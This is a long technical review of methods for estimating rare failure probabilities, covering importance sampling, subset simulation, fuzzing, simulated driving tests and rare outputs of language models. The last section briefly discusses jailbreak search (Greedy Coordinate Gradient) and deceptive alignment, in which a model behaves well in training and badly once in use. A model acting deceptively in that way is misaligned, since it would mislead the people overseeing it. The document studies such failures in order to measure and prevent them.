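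In theory, the estimate has a standard error of about 100. The analyst's study gives about 0.000003 because it calculates the error from the weights of the draws it obtained. Those draws would have been the same if the lower region did not exist, so no statistic computed from them can show whether it does. The effective sample size of the failing draws is about 82 either way. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects this statistic to the χ²-divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the distribution it should approximate. That connection implies a theoretical effective sample size of 6 × 10⁻¹³ here. Repeating the study with new random seeds would give the same wrong answer, as would increasing the sample until the estimate is stable.

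*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that the estimated variance is unreliable as a general test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the test will probably pass on any given problem, however bad the proposal distribution. The sample size in the proof is extremely large, but the paper also reports misleadingly small error estimates in an ordinary simulation with up to a million draws.

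One suggested check is to calculate the largest single weight's share of the total weight, average it over repeated samples, and require the average to be below, say, 1%. This check can fail, for example when one rarely sampled point has about half the probability. The two-region system is similar. With 4,500 draws, the largest weight among the failures is only about 0.2% of the total, so the study would pass the check.

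### How many draws a proposal needs

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a proposal g is from the ideal one, which has density f(x)/p inside the failure region:

D = average of ln[f(x) / (p g(x))] over failures x, as they occur in use.

D is zero for the ideal proposal and grows when failures that are common in use are rare under g. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that importance sampling needs roughly e^D draws to estimate a rare failure probability, provided the logarithm in the formula for D is close to its average for most failures. With far fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low, because the sample misses the most heavily weighted failures.

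For crude random sampling, e^D is 1/p, the average number of runs per failure. So e^D is about the fewest runs that give a usable estimate, and a coefficient of variation of 10% takes more. For the system that fails only above 4, e^D is about 32,000 with crude random sampling, 4 with the proposal centred at 4, and 5,200 with the proposal centred at 8. This is why 450 draws from the proposal centred at 8 usually give an estimate that is far too low.

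In the two-region example, e^D is about a billion, but a billion draws would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the lower region. The rule fails because the logarithm is very high for failures in the lower region and low for those in the upper one, so it is not close to its average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that covers such cases. The number of draws must be large compared with f(x)/(p g(x)) for nearly all failures that occur in use. For the lower region, this means more than 10¹⁴ draws.

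The required number of draws can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose that each input is a switch, that each switch is independently on in 70% of failures, and that the proposal turns each one on 50% of the time. Each switch then adds 0.082 to D:

| Number of switches | Approximate draws needed, e^D |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3,700 |
| 200 | 14 million |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10³⁵ |

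The rule is rough, and with 100 switches the answer could be off by a factor of about 50. With 1,000 switches, no feasible sample would be enough, even though the proposal looks only slightly wrong for each switch.

Adaptive methods have a similar problem when they locate the failure region from a few failures. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, the failure boundary is flat, and the analyst centres the proposal on the average of k independent failures without changing its spread. A formula from Beh and colleagues implies that the error in the centre multiplies the number of draws needed by roughly e^(d/(2k)), where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this factor is about 150 for 100 failures and about 70 billion for 20 failures.

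Rarity alone does not necessarily make the reported failure rate too low. Beh and colleagues proved that, for a flat boundary and the best-fitting normal proposal, D approaches 0.42 as failures become rarer. They leave open whether a similar result holds for boundaries of other shapes.

In practice, the analyst cannot calculate D, because that requires knowing how failures are distributed. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and expect that estimates of D from the same draws would be unreliable too.

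### Counterexamples to exponential tilting

The analyst in the first example picked the less likely of two failure regions, but picking the more likely one can still give an estimate that is too low. If the system fails above 4 or below −4.1, the most likely failure point is 4, and the standard method centres the proposal there. Studies will report a failure rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the true rate is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵.

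In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) proved that such problems can occur when the analyst chooses the tilt using large deviations theory, which identifies the most likely way for a rare event to happen. In some of their examples, the estimator's variance increases as the event becomes rarer, and it can be infinite. In all the examples, the event can occur in more than one way.

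Moving the simple system's limits from 3 and −3.1 to 4 and −4.1 similarly raises the variance of a single weighted draw from about 3,700 to 4 million, while the variance of a crude draw falls from 0.002 to 0.00005. Glasserman and Wang fix their examples by giving explicit weight to the less likely paths, which requires knowing what those paths are.

### When the score leads subset simulation the wrong way

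Subset simulation relies on the performance score to guide the samples towards failure. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed cases where the score leads the samples away from the main failure region.

One example has two standard normal inputs. The system fails if the first exceeds 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or if the second exceeds 5, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The score is the smaller of two safety margins, one for each input. As the inputs rise, the first margin shrinks slowly up to 3.5 and quickly after that, while the second shrinks quickly up to 2 and slowly after that. At moderate values, the second input therefore looks much more dangerous than it is.

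Suppose the algorithm keeps the 20% of samples closest to failure at each level. By the third threshold, only about 1% of the samples should be on the route to the main failure region. With 500 samples per level, about one of the 100 starting points for the next level should be on this route, and many runs have none. A run that loses the route gives a failure rate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 110 times too low.

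Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated this test 10,000 times. The average estimate was close to the true value, but most runs were far too low and a few were far too high. They also tested a repair, which divides the input space into sets of directions from the origin and gives each set its own thresholds, so that samples remain in all of them:

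| Method | Samples per level | Average runs per study | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 500 | 4,500 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 78 |
| Subset simulation | 4,000 | 29,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 5 |
| Directional, good division | 500 | 4,800 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 3 |
| Directional, poor division | 500 | 5,100 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 76 |

With 500 samples per level, subset simulation had a coefficient of variation of 290%. Crude random sampling with the same number of runs would have had one of about 260%, so subset simulation had lost its usual advantage in precision.

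The poor division put the main failure region and half of the smaller one in the same set, where the samples could again follow the wrong route. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that engineers base the divisions on what they already know about how a system fails. Without such knowledge, the obvious choice is to split every input at zero, but 20 inputs would then give about a million sets.

*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes another modification for cases where the chains miss part of the failure region. The paper attributes this to the shape of the input domain or to the performance score.

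Breitung objects more broadly that subset simulation's estimate can depend on how the analyst writes the score, even when the failure region stays the same. In the example above, using the plain distances to the limits of 4 and 5 as margins would lead the samples towards the main region. He recommends subset simulation only when a separate method can verify the result, and prefers a geometric search for the most likely failure points. That search also has to start from several places to find every region.

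When failure regions are equally important, a run that misses some of them can still estimate the total failure rate correctly, because the remaining samples can represent the missing regions. In a system with four equally likely failure regions, he found that only 9 of 50 runs reached all four, and he therefore expected the estimates to be too low. Kanjilal and Bect ran a similar system 10,000 times and found no underestimation on average.

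### A blind test of the methods

Researchers usually test a new method on functions they can inspect, which makes it easier to choose settings that work. To prevent this, TNO organised the Black-box Reliability Challenge, which ran from March to December 2019, and the functions stayed secret until it ended. According to the challenge's *Introduction*, participants ran their methods on their own computers, sent inputs to the organisers' servers and received only the outputs.

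The challenge's *Reliability problems* page lists 27 scored problems, 16 with a single performance function and 11 with several. They have 2 to 225 inputs and failure probabilities from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 36%. Two come from Breitung's work, including the function with misleading margins.

The organisers published the spread of answers as plots on the challenge's *Results* page, without a numerical summary or the participants' names. The plots compare reliability indices, β, which makes some serious errors look small. On the misleading function, the error from finding only the minor region would be obvious, because β would be 5 instead of 4. The other Breitung problem has four equal regions and a β of 4.81. Counting only two of them would halve the estimated failure probability but raise β only to about 4.95.

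### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

An analyst can rule out a failure region that no run reached only by assuming how the untested inputs relate to the tested ones.

**Monotone failure.** In some systems, raising an input can only bring failure closer. If such a system is safe at one point, it is also safe wherever no input exceeds its value at that point. With two independent standard normal inputs, one safe run with both at 4 proves that the failure probability is at most 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This bound is certain, so it needs no confidence level.

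The bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. In the earlier system, which fails when 100 inputs sum to more than 35, a run with every input at 0.35 is just safe. But the chance that all 100 inputs are at or below 0.35 is about 10⁻²⁰, so we learn almost nothing about the failure rate from this run.

Engineers can sometimes establish monotonicity from physics. For a simple beam, a heavier load or weaker steel never makes the beam safer. Testing can disprove monotonicity by finding one counterexample, but it cannot prove monotonicity for a black box. Monotonicity does not hold in the two-region example, where both high and low values cause failure.

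If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs (a Lipschitz condition), a run with margin m proves that every input within a distance of m/L is safe. In the two-region example, L is 1 when the margin is the distance to the nearer limit. A single run at X = 0.05 then has a margin of 3.95, which proves that everything between −3.9 and 4 is safe. The resulting bound of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ equals the true failure probability.

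If the analyst could show only that L is at most 2, the same run would cover half that distance on each side. More runs could fill the gap here, but with d inputs, covering the same region would take at least 2^d runs, because each would cover a ball of only half the radius. That is about 1,000 runs for ten inputs and 10³⁰ for 100.

The limit on how steeply the score can change has to come from the system's equations or, for a neural network, from a calculation on its weights. The steepest change seen in testing is not enough, since the score could change more steeply in an untested region. The limit also rules out sudden jumps, so it cannot apply to a score that is only pass or fail.

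The analyst may be able to certify an outer boundary by proving that all failures lie inside some region, even without knowing exactly where. If that region has a probability of one in 1,000, the analyst can draw inputs from the usage distribution, discard those outside the region without running the system, and test the rest. If 2,995 runs produce no failures, Wilks' formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 inputs inside the region fail. The overall failure probability is then below one in a million at the same confidence. Without the boundary, establishing this would take about three million runs.

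Deep-PrAE, introduced in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), uses a neural network to learn such a boundary. It starts with samples from any search algorithm, such as the cross-entropy method, and trains a classifier to separate failures from safe runs. Arief, Bai and colleagues explain in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that the method combines the learned region with dominating points, the locally most likely points that importance sampling has to cover. The aim is to bound the failure probability and avoid what they call "dangerous under-estimation".

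If the learned region contains every failure, the bound is close to the true rate when the classifier is good, and too high but still valid when it is weak. A classifier cannot guarantee this from its training samples alone. The 450 draws in the two-region example, for instance, would give a classifier no basis for marking inputs below −3.9 as failures. Monotonicity could provide the guarantee. If the system is monotone, no failures can lie below any point tested as safe, so the outer boundary can follow those points. The certificate is then only as reliable as the evidence that the system is monotone.

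### Errors in the usage distribution

All these guarantees depend on the analyst having the right usage distribution. If that distribution is wrong, the methods estimate the system's failure probability under conditions that differ from those of actual use.

Small errors in the assumed input distribution matter more for rarer failures. If a normal input with mean 0 has a true standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, the chance of exceeding 4 is 2.2 times the calculated value, and the chance of exceeding 5 is 3.3 times. Ruling out a standard deviation 5% above the estimate with 95% confidence would take around 540 measurements of the input.

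Assuming that inputs are independent can cause larger errors. The chance that two independent standard normal inputs both exceed 3 is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 45 times higher.

The tail of a distribution is especially hard to check because few data fall there. In one of Breitung's examples, a system fails when 1.5x₁² + x₂² exceeds 52. The input x₁ is normal, while x₂ is normal up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond that. The failure probability is about two in a million, but assuming that both inputs are normal throughout gives about seven in a billion, some 300 times too low. Only about one measurement of x₂ in 4,300 would exceed 3.5, so several thousand measurements could easily fail to show the difference.

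The analyst can reweight the same runs for several plausible distributions, as Donfack-Siewe and colleagues did for the aircraft door, to see how much the estimate depends on the choice of distribution. Narrowing that choice takes more data on how often different conditions occur in use, which further runs of the system don't provide.

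## What have software testing and driving simulation shown about turning a search for failures into a rate?

Software engineers have long argued about whether to test a program with the inputs its users will give it or with inputs chosen to break it. The first approach, operational testing, is crude random sampling from the usage distribution, so Wilks' formula applies. Directed testing concentrates on inputs the tester suspects will cause failures, such as strange values or inputs to features that have failed before. It is an early form of red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Directed testing often finds more bugs per test, but the share of tests that fail is not the failure rate in use, because the tester has made failures more likely by an unknown amount.

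### Why directed tests give little confidence

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) studies a common form of systematic testing in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups, for example by program feature, and tries at least one input from each group. Real groups mix inputs that work with inputs that fail, so a successful test proves little about the rest of its group. If all the inputs in each group succeeded or failed together, one successful test per group would prove the program correct.

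Suppose a program's inputs fall into 1,000 equally common groups, and every input in one group fails while all the others work. One test per group is certain to find the failure, while 1,000 random tests find it 63% of the time. This is the best case for testing by group when the groups are equally common. When Hamlet and Taylor simulated less tidy programs, mostly with 25 groups, random testing was usually at least 80% as likely as testing by group to find a failure. They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps only when testers already know where failures are likely and run more tests there.

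Confidence in reliability depends far more on the number of tests than on how cleverly the tester chooses the groups. In Hamlet and Taylor's comparison, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate at 99% confidence takes 4.6 million operational tests with no failures, while 100 successful tests, one per group, support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

A clean result is even weaker evidence when the tests come from earlier debugging. Once programmers fix the bugs those tests exposed, the tests will pass, but they were aimed at bugs that no longer exist. Hamlet and Taylor did not recommend random testing for everyday use either, since running millions of tests is practical only if a machine can check the answers. To find bugs, they suggested testing most heavily where trouble is likely, such as in code written by the least experienced programmer or in a routine a designer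 feels uneasy about.

### When directed testing still makes a program more reliable

Eight years later, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asked which kind of testing leaves a better program after the programmers have fixed what it finds. They gave each failure region two probabilities. Its failure rate, q, is the chance that one input in use lands there, and its detection rate, d, is the chance that one directed test does. If every detected region gets a perfect fix, the average failure probability after T tests is

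Σ q(1 − d)^T for directed testing, and Σ q(1 − q)^T for operational testing.

With a single failure region, directed testing is better whenever its chance of hitting the region on each test, d, is greater than the chance of hitting it in ordinary use, q. If a region causes one failure in a million uses but directed tests hit it once in 100 tries, 300 directed tests have a 95% chance of finding it, while operational testing would need three million tests for the same chance.

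With several regions, the method that finds the most failures may not produce the most reliable program. In one example, Frankl and colleagues gave a program one large failure region with a rate of 0.01 and five small ones with a rate of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.015. The target was a failure probability of 0.01 or less, which required fixing either the large region or all five small ones. Each method had six tests. The directed tester used one test per region and had only a 1% chance of finding the large one:

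| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Average failure probability afterwards | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9% | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
| Directed, always finds each small region | 100% | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Directed, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Directed, 50% chance for each small region | 97% | 0.0124 | 4.1% |

(The published table gives an average of 0.0010 for the second row, but the stated detection rates imply 0.0099.)

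In the last row, the tester almost always finds a failure but is still less likely to reach the target than someone who tests at random. So the number of failures found is a poor guide to how often the remaining ones will occur in use. Frankl and colleagues thought that directed testing may be the only way to further improve the reliability of programs that must hardly ever fail. But it cannot show how reliable the program has become.

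### A bound for tests that do not match real use

A tester who knows how often each kind of input occurs in use can bound the failure probability even if the tests contain a different mix of inputs. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out such a bound for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when an accident begins. At Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers tested the computer-based protection system on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000. The usual calculation assumes that each type of accident appears in the tests as often as it would in operation, but nobody knows those frequencies exactly.

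Suppose that demands fall into separate classes, that class i makes up a share pᵢ of real use, and that the system passes all nᵢ tests in that class. If the unknown failure probability within the class is qᵢ, the chance of a completely clean result is at most

e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ).

At 95% confidence, the analyst can rule out any combination of qᵢ that makes this less than 5%. The remaining combinations satisfy Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln 20, or about 3. Among these, the worst one for the overall failure probability, Σ pᵢqᵢ, puts all the failures in the class with the most use per test. The upper confidence bound is therefore

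3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

A class's importance weight is its share of use divided by its share of the tests. If none of N tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is the usual 3/N multiplied by the largest weight.

In the paper's numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the tests match real use, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, its weight is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%. The 3,000 tests are then worth only about 59 tests that match real use, roughly the number needed to show 95% reliability with 95% confidence. An exact calculation gives a bound of 4.0%, so the simple formula is somewhat cautious. An older formula gives 0.2%, about 19 times too low.

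Extra tests in the right class offset most of the increase in the bound. If any one class's share of use might be ten percentage points higher than expected, adding 300 tests to the rarest class keeps the worst-case bound to about 2.3 times the original. Adding 300 to every class restores the original bound. But if the tester skips a class that makes up 2% of use, testing the other classes cannot bring the bound below 2%.

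The method still requires independent tests, no failures, and a reliable way to recognise a failure. It also assumes that each class has the same failure probability in testing as in use. A tester who picks unusual inputs within a class breaks this assumption, but the bound still holds if those inputs are at least as likely to fail as the ones that occur in use.

### Fuzzing as a search for new species

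Fuzzing is the automated generation of test inputs, often by making random changes to existing files, to see whether a program crashes. A fuzzer can run thousands of tests per second, and the person running it has to decide when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared this person to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. Each generated input is an insect, and its species is the behaviour it triggers, such as the path the program takes through its code.

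The tool that Böhme borrowed is the Good–Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces with the story of Alan Turing and the Enigma machine. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests, the estimated chance that the next test shows something new is

f₁/n.

If n + 1 tests are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to have come last. The last test finds a new species exactly when that species appears only once among all n + 1 tests. So the average chance of a discovery after n tests is the average number of species seen once in n + 1 tests, divided by n + 1. For large samples, this is almost the same as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen once in n tests.

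If no bug has appeared so far, the first one would be a new species, provided the tool can recognise it. The chance that the next input triggers a bug, which Böhme calls the residual risk, is therefore no higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. If 50 species have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the Good–Turing estimate puts the residual risk at no more than about 5 × 10⁻⁵, with no stated confidence level. If the inputs are independent, Wilks' formula gives a tighter 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a million tests without a bug, so the Good–Turing estimate is more useful for showing whether the fuzzer is still finding new species than for bounding the residual risk.

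Both figures concern the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may look nothing like a user's files. A fault that fuzzing triggers once in a billion inputs could occur every day in an office. Turning the residual risk into a failure probability in use would require importance weights, which a fuzzer doesn't normally provide.

The estimate can also be far too high, because one run often reaches many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give a hypothetical program whose 100th run enters a long, unexplored branch. If each piece of code is a species, the number of species seen exactly once jumps to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen in no other run. There are three such runs, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03.

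Their method had about a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's error in tests on real programs with independently generated inputs. It still overestimated the chance of finding an actual bug by average factors of roughly 40 to 350 on four programs, because most new behaviour is harmless.

### When the fuzzer learns from its own results

The most widely used fuzzers, called greybox fuzzers, keep any input that reaches new code and make further changes to it, so their inputs are not independent. Suppose a bug lies behind two checks, and a random change has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing each. A fuzzer that always starts from the same file might reach the bug once in a million tries. If a fuzzer instead saves an input that passes the first check, it can reach the bug once in 1,000 tries from that input. The risk that the next input triggers the bug has therefore risen during the search, and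 counts from before the rise underestimate it.

In his first study, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months, reported reasonably accurate estimates, and found this adaptive bias tolerable. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that the standard estimators systematically understated the risk. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

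They proposed two kinds of correction. The reset estimator counts only behaviours seen exactly once since a recent point when the fuzzer added an input to its collection. The mean-local estimator uses a separate record for each saved input to estimate the chance that changing that input will reveal something new. It then averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

Lee and Böhme compared both corrections with a version of the mean-local estimator that also groups pieces of code first seen in the same run. They used eight programs, with 20 day-long searches on each. These are the typical errors in the chance of discovering new code, with the range across the programs:

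| Estimator | Direction | Typical factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Too low | 2,600 | 100 to 195,000 |
| Mean-local | Too high | 70 | 13 to 740 |
| Mean-local with grouping | Too high | 33 | 2 to 680 |

An estimate 33 times too high can keep a search running long after it has become unproductive, even though a safety engineer would rather overestimate than underestimate. Part of the excess comes from newly saved inputs, which get a high default estimate until the fuzzer has tried changing them. None of the three is a confidence bound, and even a perfect version would describe only the next step of this search.

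Another recent approach extrapolates from the severity of observed problems. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* fits an extreme value distribution to the largest differences that a fuzzer finds between runs of Java libraries, where a large difference can reveal secret information. The method did better than simpler statistical methods in 14.3% of cases and equally well in 64.2%, so it did worse in about a fifth.

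### Adversarial evaluation of learned agents

In a simulator, the tester controls the random draws and can record how much the search has changed their probabilities. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this to estimate failure rates for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They tested a simulated humanoid and a simulated racing car. Crude random sampling could miss all of these agents' failures, sometimes even when it used as much computation as the training.

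The search began with a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. A good agent rarely fails, so its own record contains too few failures to train such a network. The team instead trained the network on less robust versions of the agent, which fail more often, and used it to choose starting conditions for the final agent.

Starting conditions alone do not settle the outcome, because chance can affect the rest of the run. If f(x) is the probability of failure from starting conditions x, the variance of the estimate is lowest when the proposal is proportional to

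usage probability × √f(x).

A starting condition that is 100 times as dangerous as another should get only ten times as much extra sampling. Suppose all failures come from 0.1% of starting conditions, each with a 1% chance of failure. The overall failure probability is then one in 100,000, and crude sampling needs about ten million runs for a coefficient of variation of 10%. The best proposal samples only the dangerous conditions, but it still needs about 9,900 runs because 99% of runs from those conditions succeed.

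The tester can compute the weights because they know how the simulator draws its starting conditions. If the tester draws from that distribution and keeps each condition with a probability proportional to √f̂(x), where f̂ is the network's prediction, the weight of a kept condition is the average of √f̂ over the simulator's distribution, divided by √f̂(x). Computing the average requires running only the network, which is much faster than simulating the agent. An inaccurate network makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as its predictions never reach zero.

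Uesato and colleagues reported finding failures and estimating their rates several orders of magnitude faster than crude random sampling, in minutes to hours instead of days. The main danger is missing a weakness that the final agent has but earlier versions lacked. If there is one, the network may predict almost no chance of failure in the conditions that expose it, and a realistic number of runs may never include them.

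### Self-driving cars in simulated traffic

For a self-driving car, the search has to vary the behaviour of other road users as well as the starting positions. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a simulator that could test a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret camera images. They learned a model of ordinary highway driving from recorded traffic and used it as the usage distribution.

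They then used the cross-entropy method to shift the traffic model's random parameters towards dangerous situations. The performance score was the time left before a collision. They knew the densities of both the original and the altered distributions, so they could calculate the importance weights. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than crude random sampling in the same simulator. The gain over driving on real roads was larger, partly because many computers can simulate traffic at once.

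Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in sharply, when these are most likely to cause a crash. Most moments in traffic contain no useful information about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

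Each altered choice has its own importance weight, and the weight of a whole run is the product of these weights. If a car would cut in with probability 0.001 in ordinary traffic and the trained version does so with probability 0.5, that choice contributes a factor of 0.002. A crash in a run with two such choices therefore counts as four millionths of a crash. Moments where the cars' behaviour is unchanged contribute a factor of 1. Small changes at every moment of a long drive would multiply into very uneven weights, as with the 1,000 slightly mismatched switches in the earlier example.

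Feng and colleagues also put a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. They estimated that their method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speed-up is for estimating the crash rate in their traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the weights will be wrong, which will make the estimate of the real crash rate wrong too. Combining simulation with real-world tests, as in *Sim2Val*, deals with part of this problem.

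### Finding the likeliest failure without its rate

Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems* (2015) to examine software that warns pilots when two aircraft are too close. A search algorithm chooses the random events in a simulated encounter. It receives a reward for causing a near-collision and a penalty for each improbable event, which steers it toward likely failures.

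Ranking failures by probability helps engineers decide what to fix, because a failure that requires ten unlikely coincidences matters less than one that requires only a slight delay. Earlier random or directed tests may have missed both. The method uses the same probabilities as importance sampling, but only to rank failures, and it does not add up the probabilities of all the other failures.

Two systems can have very different failure rates even when their most likely failures are equally likely. In the earlier example with ten inputs, a system that fails in every direction beyond 4 units fails about 3,000 times as often as one with a flat boundary at the same distance, but a perfect search for the most likely failure would give equally likely results for both. An importance sampling proposal centred on that failure would give a reliable rate only if it also covered the failures that the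 search did not find.

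## How are rare language-model failures estimated across many prompts?

A language model's prompts come from its users, and nobody has a formula for how likely each prompt is, whereas the tester of a driving simulator knows the probability of every random event. Much of the research therefore uses artificial prompts with known probabilities. The failure probability is then the chance that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution produces an answer with some yes-or-no property, such as containing dangerous instructions. Estimation is hard when this chance is too small to measure by crude random sampling.

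Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns the prompt into lists of numbers called activations. From the final activations, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt.

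### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this problem at the Alignment Research Center. They used three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), with one, two and four layers. They drew each token of a prompt independently from a fixed distribution, such as English words weighted by how often they occur, and counted a failure whenever the model chose a particular target token next.

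The true probabilities came from running each model on 4.3 billion random prompts from each of eight distributions. The targets were up to 256 tokens per distribution, chosen from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. The first applies exponential tilting to each position in the prompt, multiplying a token's usual probability by e^(s/T), where s estimates how much the token raises the target's logit and T controls the strength of the tilt. The method calculates s from the model's gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes in the input, and updates it as it samples new prompts. It treats each token's effect separately, so it can miss a target that becomes likely only when two tokens match.

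The second method multiplies the probability of the whole prompt by e^(logit/T). It draws prompts by Markov chain Monte Carlo, replacing one token at a time and using gradients to choose promising replacements. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

### Recombining activations

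The third method, quadratic logit decomposition, can give a positive estimate even if none of the sampled prompts causes a failure. It records the final activations from n random prompts and splits each into two parts, the component along one chosen direction and everything else. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be paired with any second part, so n runs provide n² combinations, or about 4.2 billion from 65,000 runs. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

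Suppose each part is a standard normal number and the target appears when the two parts sum to more than 5.66, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A thousand ordinary runs would have only a 3% chance of including the target, but the million combinations of their parts would include it 32 times on average. If the target depended on the first part alone, recombining would not help, because the combinations would contain only the same thousand first parts. The direction should therefore be chosen so that both parts influence the target roughly equally.

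Wu and Hilton rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then find the shortest activation vector that produces the target, much as engineers look for the most likely failure point, and use its direction.

A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. These are the typical factors by which each method's estimates were wrong, calculated from the published squared errors across all eight distributions:

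| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, and tilting whole prompts worked best on the largest model, probably because its tokens interact more. Which method was more accurate also depended on the prompt distribution. With four layers and a fill-in-the-blanks prompt, the whole-prompt method was typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, compared with 8.5 for the separate-token method. With Spanish text, the separate-token method did better, with a typical error factor of 6.4 compared with 9 for the whole-prompt method.

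An analyst would probably do worse in practice, because these figures include a correction fitted to the known true probabilities. Quadratic logit decomposition also stopped improving with more runs before it matched the accuracy of importance sampling, because uncorrelated activations are not necessarily independent.

### Why examples of failure are not enough

Importance sampling depends on finding failing prompts, which is also the aim of red teaming. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can compute the weights. But if the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero, no matter how many exist.

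They illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate the code's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

An estimate that needs no examples of failure could also help prevent failures. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which finds failing inputs and trains the model on them. A method based on activations might reduce failures that no search has found.

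Wu and Hilton were particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and badly once its inputs look like real use. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real prompt some probability. The estimation method would then have to detect a tiny chance of catastrophic behaviour.

### Splitting in activation space

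In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling on the same benchmark often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest targets. They instead applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations, which can change in small steps, whereas replacing a token changes the prompt abruptly. Multilevel splitting approaches failure through a series of rising thresholds on a performance score, here the target's logit minus the highest other logit.

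The method records activations from random prompts, rescales them, and fits a heavy-tailed t distribution to each component. It then samples from the fitted distribution beyond each threshold in turn. Only the last step of the model has to run on each sample.

This introduces a new bias, because the method estimates how often failures occur under the fitted distribution. Some of the activations it samples may not correspond to any real prompt. The fit also treats components as independent, so real components may reach extreme values together more often than it predicts. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially for prompts made of hexadecimal characters, to a poor fit in the tails. Longer sampling would not correct these errors. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

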